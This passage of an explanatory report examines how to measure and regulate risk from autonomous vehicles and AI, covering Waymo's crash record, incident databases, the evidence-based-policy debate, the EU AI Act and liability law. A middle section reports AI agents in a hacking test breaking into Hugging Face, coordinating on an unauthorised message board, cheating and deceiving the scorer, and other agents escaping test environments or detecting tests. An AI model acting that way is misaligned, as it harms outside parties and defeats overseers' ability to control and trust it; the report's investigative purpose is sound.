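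The institute's researchers also counted 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. They couldn't say whether either was safer than Waymo, because neither published its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. This can show where driverless cars do relatively well, for example at intersections. But a driverless car that was twice as likely as a human-driven one to have every type of crash would have the same mix.

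### Deaths, new software and school buses

Waymo's record doesn't establish its death rate. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) puts the US road death rate at about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The death rate on city streets may also differ from the national average. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

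Waymo also points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, but simulating old crashes can't reveal the kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

Waymo combines miles from all versions of its software because separate records would be too small to support firm conclusions. This makes a recent decline in safety hard to detect. If an update in June 2026 had doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 15 million miles, roughly a month's driving, it would have caused about ten extra crashes, and the overall reduction would have been 81 per cent instead of 82. Waymo says it evaluates every new version before release. That evaluation is more informative about a new version than the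 combined record is.

The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone near Burlingame, and the state said such incursions kept happening. Waymo replied that the incidents there had involved no collisions or injuries. Both statements can be true, and Waymo's good record on city streets doesn't show how dangerous its cars are around road workers on a freeway.

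Even a recorded failure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system faced the situation in which it failed. For example, after Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, the company updated its software and said the fix was fully in place on 17 November 2025. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, is now investigating whether the fix worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after that date, although Waymo's recall filing mentions no collisions.

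The later incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the problem. They don't show whether it reduced the rate, because Waymo was driving much more by then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The cars drove more than 90 million additional miles there over the next six months. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it, and how often they drove past them.

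### When security tests reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

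The investigators studied the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats. Their aim therefore seems to have been a good score, not damage to Hugging Face. A list of the damage could not have supported that conclusion. It also could not have shown that one agent noticed the malicious activity and decided to stay out of it, as readers discuss in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

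The conclusions about motive are still tentative. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved. Because there was so much material, they used another OpenAI model to help read it, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behaviour.

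Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The damage in such a case can be a poor guide to the behaviour. Suppose testers tell a model it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model ignores signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into a company's systems.

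If the testers had configured the network correctly, the same model could have made the same choices without harming anyone. It would have been just as reckless, but no incident database would have recorded a break-in. The damage can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that had seen no sign of a real system, and had good reason to believe the testers, might have done as much harm with much less fault. Assessors therefore have to ask what evidence a model had at the time, just as an investigator would ask what the shipyard foreman could have known about the dust.

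METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many incidents went unnoticed.

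### Counting cheats instead of harms

Testers can measure how often each model misbehaves by putting them all in the same situations. For example, they can give each model tasks that are easier to cheat on than to solve, and count the runs in which it cheats.

Such a rate avoids the two main problems with incident databases. The testers know how many runs there were, and they don't depend on journalists to notice the failures. But cheating on a test isn't itself a harm to anyone, so we need two more numbers to get from a behaviour rate to a rate of harm:

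harms per task = share of tasks that tempt the model to cheat × cheating rate × share of cheats that cause harm

Suppose 1 task in 1,000 offers a temptation to cheat and 1 cheat in 100 harms someone. A popular model that cheats in 1 per cent of tempting tasks would cause one harm per 10 million tasks. A less popular model that cheats in 50 per cent of them would cause one per 200,000. If people give the popular model 500 million tasks and the less popular model 1 million, the expected number of harms is 50 for the first and 5 for the second. The popular model would have ten times as many incidents, although the less popular model is fifty times as dangerous per task.

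A behaviour test would reveal this difference quickly. In 1,000 test runs, we should expect the popular model to cheat about 10 times and the other about 500 times, before either had harmed anyone. Over 1,000 ordinary tasks, both models would almost certainly cause no harm, so we could not tell which was worse.

The calculation assumes that both models have the same incentives to cheat and that their cheats are equally harmful. But people may trust a more capable model with more important work, where each cheat does more damage. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. A different set of scenarios could easily reverse the order of models with similar scores. A gap as wide as 1 versus 50 per cent is less likely to disappear, but it reflects only cheating and doesn't show which model would give more dangerous medical advice.

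### What carries over to the next version?

A newly released model has no incident record of its own. Anyone who uses an older model's record to assess it has to decide how similar the two models are.

The gamma-Poisson formula can represent how much weight an assessor gives an old model's record when she estimates a new model's rate of harm. Suppose the old model caused 20 harms in 10 million tasks, or 2 per million. If she gives this record a tenth of its full weight, she treats it as 2 harms in 1 million tasks. If the new model then completes 1 million tasks without causing harm, she estimates its rate at 2 harms in 2 million tasks, or 1 per million. With full weight on the old record, her estimate would be 20 in 11 million, or about 1.8 per million. She can't determine the right weight from either record, but she can run both models through the same tests. If they make similar mistakes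 at similar rates, she has some reason to give the old record more weight.

A model's known failure is usually better evidence about its successor than a clean record is. If an old model broke into real systems because it ignored signs that they were real, its makers should test the new one for the same tendency, especially if they trained both in similar ways. But an old model that never broke into anything may have lacked the skill, so its record doesn't show that a successor with the skill would be safe.

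A fix also needs testing on cases other than the one that prompted it. After the school bus incidents, for example, engineers could test a new version on buses of different shapes, buses at night, and buses partly hidden behind lorries. If they tested it only on the recorded incidents, the software might pass because it had learned those particular scenes.

### Harms that nobody logs

An incident database works best for events with a date, a place and an identifiable victim. Some harms take years to appear, as asbestos diseases did, and others are spread so thinly that nobody can identify a single case. Suppose an AI system that screens job applications gives interviews to 10 per cent of applicants from one group but only 9 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. Most applicants in both groups are rejected, and no individual can tell whether bias was the reason. If a million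 people from the second group apply, they lose about 10,000 interviews to the bias, and the AIID may not receive a single report.

Even an employer that looked for this bias might not find it. It would need about 13,500 equally qualified applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point at the usual level of statistical significance. Few employers receive that many. The company that supplies the software to hundreds of employers could combine their results, or submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's group and compare the scores.

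## Should action on AI risk wait for harm?

A government that waited for incident databases to prove that hiring software was biased might never act, because the victims rarely know they were harmed. But a rule against a danger that doesn't exist can also hurt people, for example by denying patients a useful medical tool. Researchers and lawmakers therefore disagree about how much harm, if any, must happen before governments restrict AI.

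### The case against acting on speculative risks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to measures such as licences for building powerful models, or bans on releasing models that anyone can download, when the danger may turn out not to exist. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They still want governments to do something before people get hurt.

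Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent probability of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and astronomers found out which by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also count a catastrophe caused by an AI that acts against its makers' intentions as a speculative risk. They don't count nuclear war, because we are unlikely to learn from more observations whether it will happen.

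Better evidence is a reason to wait only if it will arrive before the harm. Suppose a £10 million precaution would prevent a £1 billion disaster, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real. The expected loss without the precaution is £20 million, so a government that has to decide today should pay for it. But if a free study will show next year whether the danger is real, and the disaster cannot happen before then, the government should wait, because it will probably never need to spend the money.

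Now suppose that a real danger has a probability q of striking before the study is finished. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of pounds, is:

0.02 × (q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 10)

This is more than the £10 million cost of acting now if q is above about 49 per cent. If the danger had a 10 per cent probability of being real, acting now would be better once q was above about 9 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these figures. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to distrust any single number. But a government that has only one chance to take the precaution, and declines, is acting as if the probability were below 1 per cent.

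Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, that restrictions can themselves cause harm. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one could expose every product that uses it. Restrictions may also deprive defenders of useful tools, such as AI that finds security holes before attackers do. They add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

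They would rather governments build resilience, the capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Better email filters stop fraudulent messages whether or not an AI wrote them, and screening orders for dangerous biological materials hinders terrorists with or without a chatbot's help.

Resilience works best when a society can survive its first failure and learn from it. Automated trading may have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators then added safeguards that pause trading, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this response as a good example of regulating a new danger as it arises. Waiting for a first failure would be much harder to defend if that failure could be an engineered pandemic.

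### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* and to several politicians, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said regulation must be based on empirical evidence.

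Casper and his co-authors reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a chatbot insults a particular group, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to detect. A harm that has never happened leaves no record, and Casper's group points out that Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

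Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to list ingredients on the packet is a process rule. They accept that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

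They list fifteen goals for such rules, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistle-blowers. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen in February 2025, and Britain and the United States met one each. Later that year Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. His decisions on the two bills roughly follow the distinction between substance and process.

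Casper's group also compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and quotes a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weak for AI catastrophes, which haven't happened yet. The tobacco industry was denying harm that had already occurred. By 1965 smoking had killed a great many people, and the US Surgeon General had reported a year earlier that it caused lung cancer in men.

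Ozone depletion, another of their examples, is a closer match, because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the suspect chemicals in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the ban was a fairly easy decision, since manufacturers could use other gases in spray cans.

### The evidence dilemma

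The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it notes that the evidence is much better for some risks than for others. There is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, but the evidence about more capable future systems comes from models, laboratory studies and theory.

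In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

The dilemma is less severe for process rules, because both sides want them. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies" and support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their remaining dispute with Casper's group is over what to do while the evidence is inconclusive, a question neither side fully answers.

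Casper and colleagues don't say how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Some companies fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information gathered under the process rules persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer to the companies, but it is less reassuring to anyone who fears an early catastrophe, because process rules alone would let a company release a dangerous model once it had registered the model and filed the paperwork.

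Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. By that test, they have a strong case against licensing, which could concentrate power in a few companies for no benefit. But the test also counts against their own cautious support for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They want governments to be ready to change course if the dangers prove greater than expected. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can't recall an open model once they have released it, so a government that changed course could only stop later releases, leaving existing copies in circulation.

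Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous behavior to show up while the stakes are low. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is plausible for clumsy failures, but less so for models that can tell when they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common.

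*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, cited that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, as a reason to act at once. The incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, so this danger is no longer speculative. They are weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they don't show which restrictions would prevent one.

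### Past harm in the EU's AI Act

Lawyers often divide the law into rules that prevent harm and rules that deal with it afterwards. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) place the EU's AI Act in the first group, because it requires risk assessments in advance, and liability in the second. They argue that such assessments are not enough for systems that behave unpredictably, and that people also need an easy way to get compensation. The division is useful, but the AI Act itself combines both approaches.

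The EU AI Act defines risk in the standard way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a system can be risky before it has hurt anyone. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for listed uses such as screening job applicants. The European Commission can add a use to the list if the use falls within an area already covered and is at least as risky as those already listed.

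Past harm is one of eleven criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to list a use. It must consider how far the use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns that it will, as shown, for example, by reports to the authorities. It must also consider how many people the use could affect and how easily someone could correct a bad result. Past harm therefore strengthens the case for listing a use but isn't required. This matters for harms that people seldom report, such as biased hiring. Hiring software is already on the list.

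For general-purpose models, the Act has a cruder test that doesn't depend on past harm. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. More computing power doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, but Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a mistake usually leads to unnecessary paperwork at worst.

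Once a high-risk system is in use, its provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The provider must report once it is reasonably likely that its system was responsible, without waiting for proof. But an event counts as a serious incident only if it led to harm, so regulators may never hear about near misses comparable to the Shuttle's damaged seals.

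National authorities can also act against a high-risk system that follows all the rules. If they find that it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must require the company to remove that risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

Most duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Incident reporting and the power over compliant systems apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

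### Cadillacs that could lose their steering

American car regulation has an older example of acting before injuries accumulate. In 1977 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a defect in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. Their pitman arms, a part of the steering system, could break and leave the driver unable to steer. General Motors argued that the arms usually broke at low speed, such as during parking, and so didn't create an unreasonable risk of accidents. The court ruled that the defect was a safety matter anyway, and that the government didn't have to wait until enough people had been injured.

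The government did need evidence that the arms were breaking. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, the same court had held that a significant number of failures in normal use could prove a defect. A recall therefore requires a record of failures, but they need not have injured anyone. Waymo's recall over school buses followed the same logic, since the company mentioned no collisions in its filing.

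Regulators could treat an AI model's failures in tests in the same way. The comparison works well when everyone understands how the failure leads to harm, as with a car that has no steering. But if a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, experts may disagree about whether the explanation would help someone without laboratory skills. The Cadillac ruling supports acting on a known defect before it injures many people, but gives less support to acting on a danger whose existence is still in doubt.

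### Why did OpenAI change GPT-5's rating?

Some AI developers have taken precautions before proving that their models are dangerous. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and this rating activates extra safeguards. Nolan (2025) reported in June that the company expected its next generation of models to increase the risk of biological weapons. In July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. In August it did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

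Other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices build such weapons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the safeguards apply unless the tests are reassuring enough. Developers don't have to wait for an attack, or even estimate how likely one is, before acting. But no test can rule out a danger completely, so they still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Precautions also have drawbacks, for example when a model refuses to help a medical researcher.

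OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's rating that autumn. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the story. Employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release, and executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The summary doesn't explain the lower rating or link it to the executives' remarks.

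Better tests could have given OpenAI good reason to conclude that GPT-5 was below the threshold. If novices using GPT-5 had done no better than novices without it on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, that would have been direct evidence. Improved safeguards would be a reason to think the risk had fallen, but they wouldn't change what the model could do without them.

The absence of attacks would have been a poor reason, and nothing in the summary suggests that OpenAI relied on it. Suppose the company had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that GPT-5 could help a novice, and that a model with that ability would add a 2 per cent chance of an attack per year. Three months without an attack would lower the probability that GPT-5 could help only to about 49.9 per cent.

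The questions people asked ChatGPT are better evidence. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the same Journal investigation. Hundreds of users asked about these topics in the summer of 2025, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. The company banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and says it notifies them when a threat is credible.

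These exchanges are a little like the broken pitman arms in that regulators can examine the failures before anyone is hurt. They show that some people wanted dangerous information and that the safeguards sometimes failed, but not how many of those people meant to hurt anyone or whether they could have carried out the instructions.

### What would California have to prove?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To support that claim, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew, or should have found out, before July. The attack alone can't show that it was foreseeable, because hindsight bias can make any attack look foreseeable.

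OpenAI's own warnings may become part of the evidence. In December 2025, the company said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and was training them for defensive cybersecurity work (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). This suggests that OpenAI expected its models to become good at hacking, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI should have expected agents to break out of a test and attack another company. Earlier escapes, or staff warnings about weak barriers around the test, would be stronger evidence of that.

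The intrusion was real, but how much harm a claimant has to prove depends on the law it relies on. A company suing for negligence would have to show that the defendant's carelessness caused it a loss, but California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek penalties and court orders without showing that any particular person lost money.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account than strict liability of the benefits these models bring to people other than the developer. But victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong during a complicated training process. Ramakrishnan would therefore change negligence claims so that if a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional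 wrong, the case can go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

The three kinds of claim differ as follows:

| Claim | Foreseeability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The claimant must show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of danger and taken more care | The claimant must have suffered a loss because of the carelessness |
| Negligence under Ramakrishnan's proposal | The model's behaviour can be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer was careless | The claimant must still have suffered a loss |
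| State claim under the unfair competition law | Depends on which business practice the state challenges | The state need not prove any individual's loss |

Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a model's bad behaviour counts as evidence that its developer was careless. This inference is sound if careful developers' models rarely behave that way, but agents from all the major companies have been involved in such incidents. Either the whole industry is careless or careful developers can't yet prevent this behaviour. A jury would need evidence about the available precautions to decide which.

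When OpenAI rated GPT-5's biology risk, it acknowledged in writing that the model might help a novice cause severe harm, so it could hardly call that danger unforeseeable. But nobody has a negligence claim until someone is harmed. If the first incident harmed millions of people, their losses would far exceed what the company could pay. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for precautions against the worst outcomes.

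Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose what they find. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice on how damaging internal documents about a product's dangers can be in court. OpenAI voluntarily published its rating for GPT-5 and its expectations about hacking, and a lawyer might now advise it to publish less. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate these risks properly, which would stop companies from protecting themselves against lawsuits by choosing not to look.
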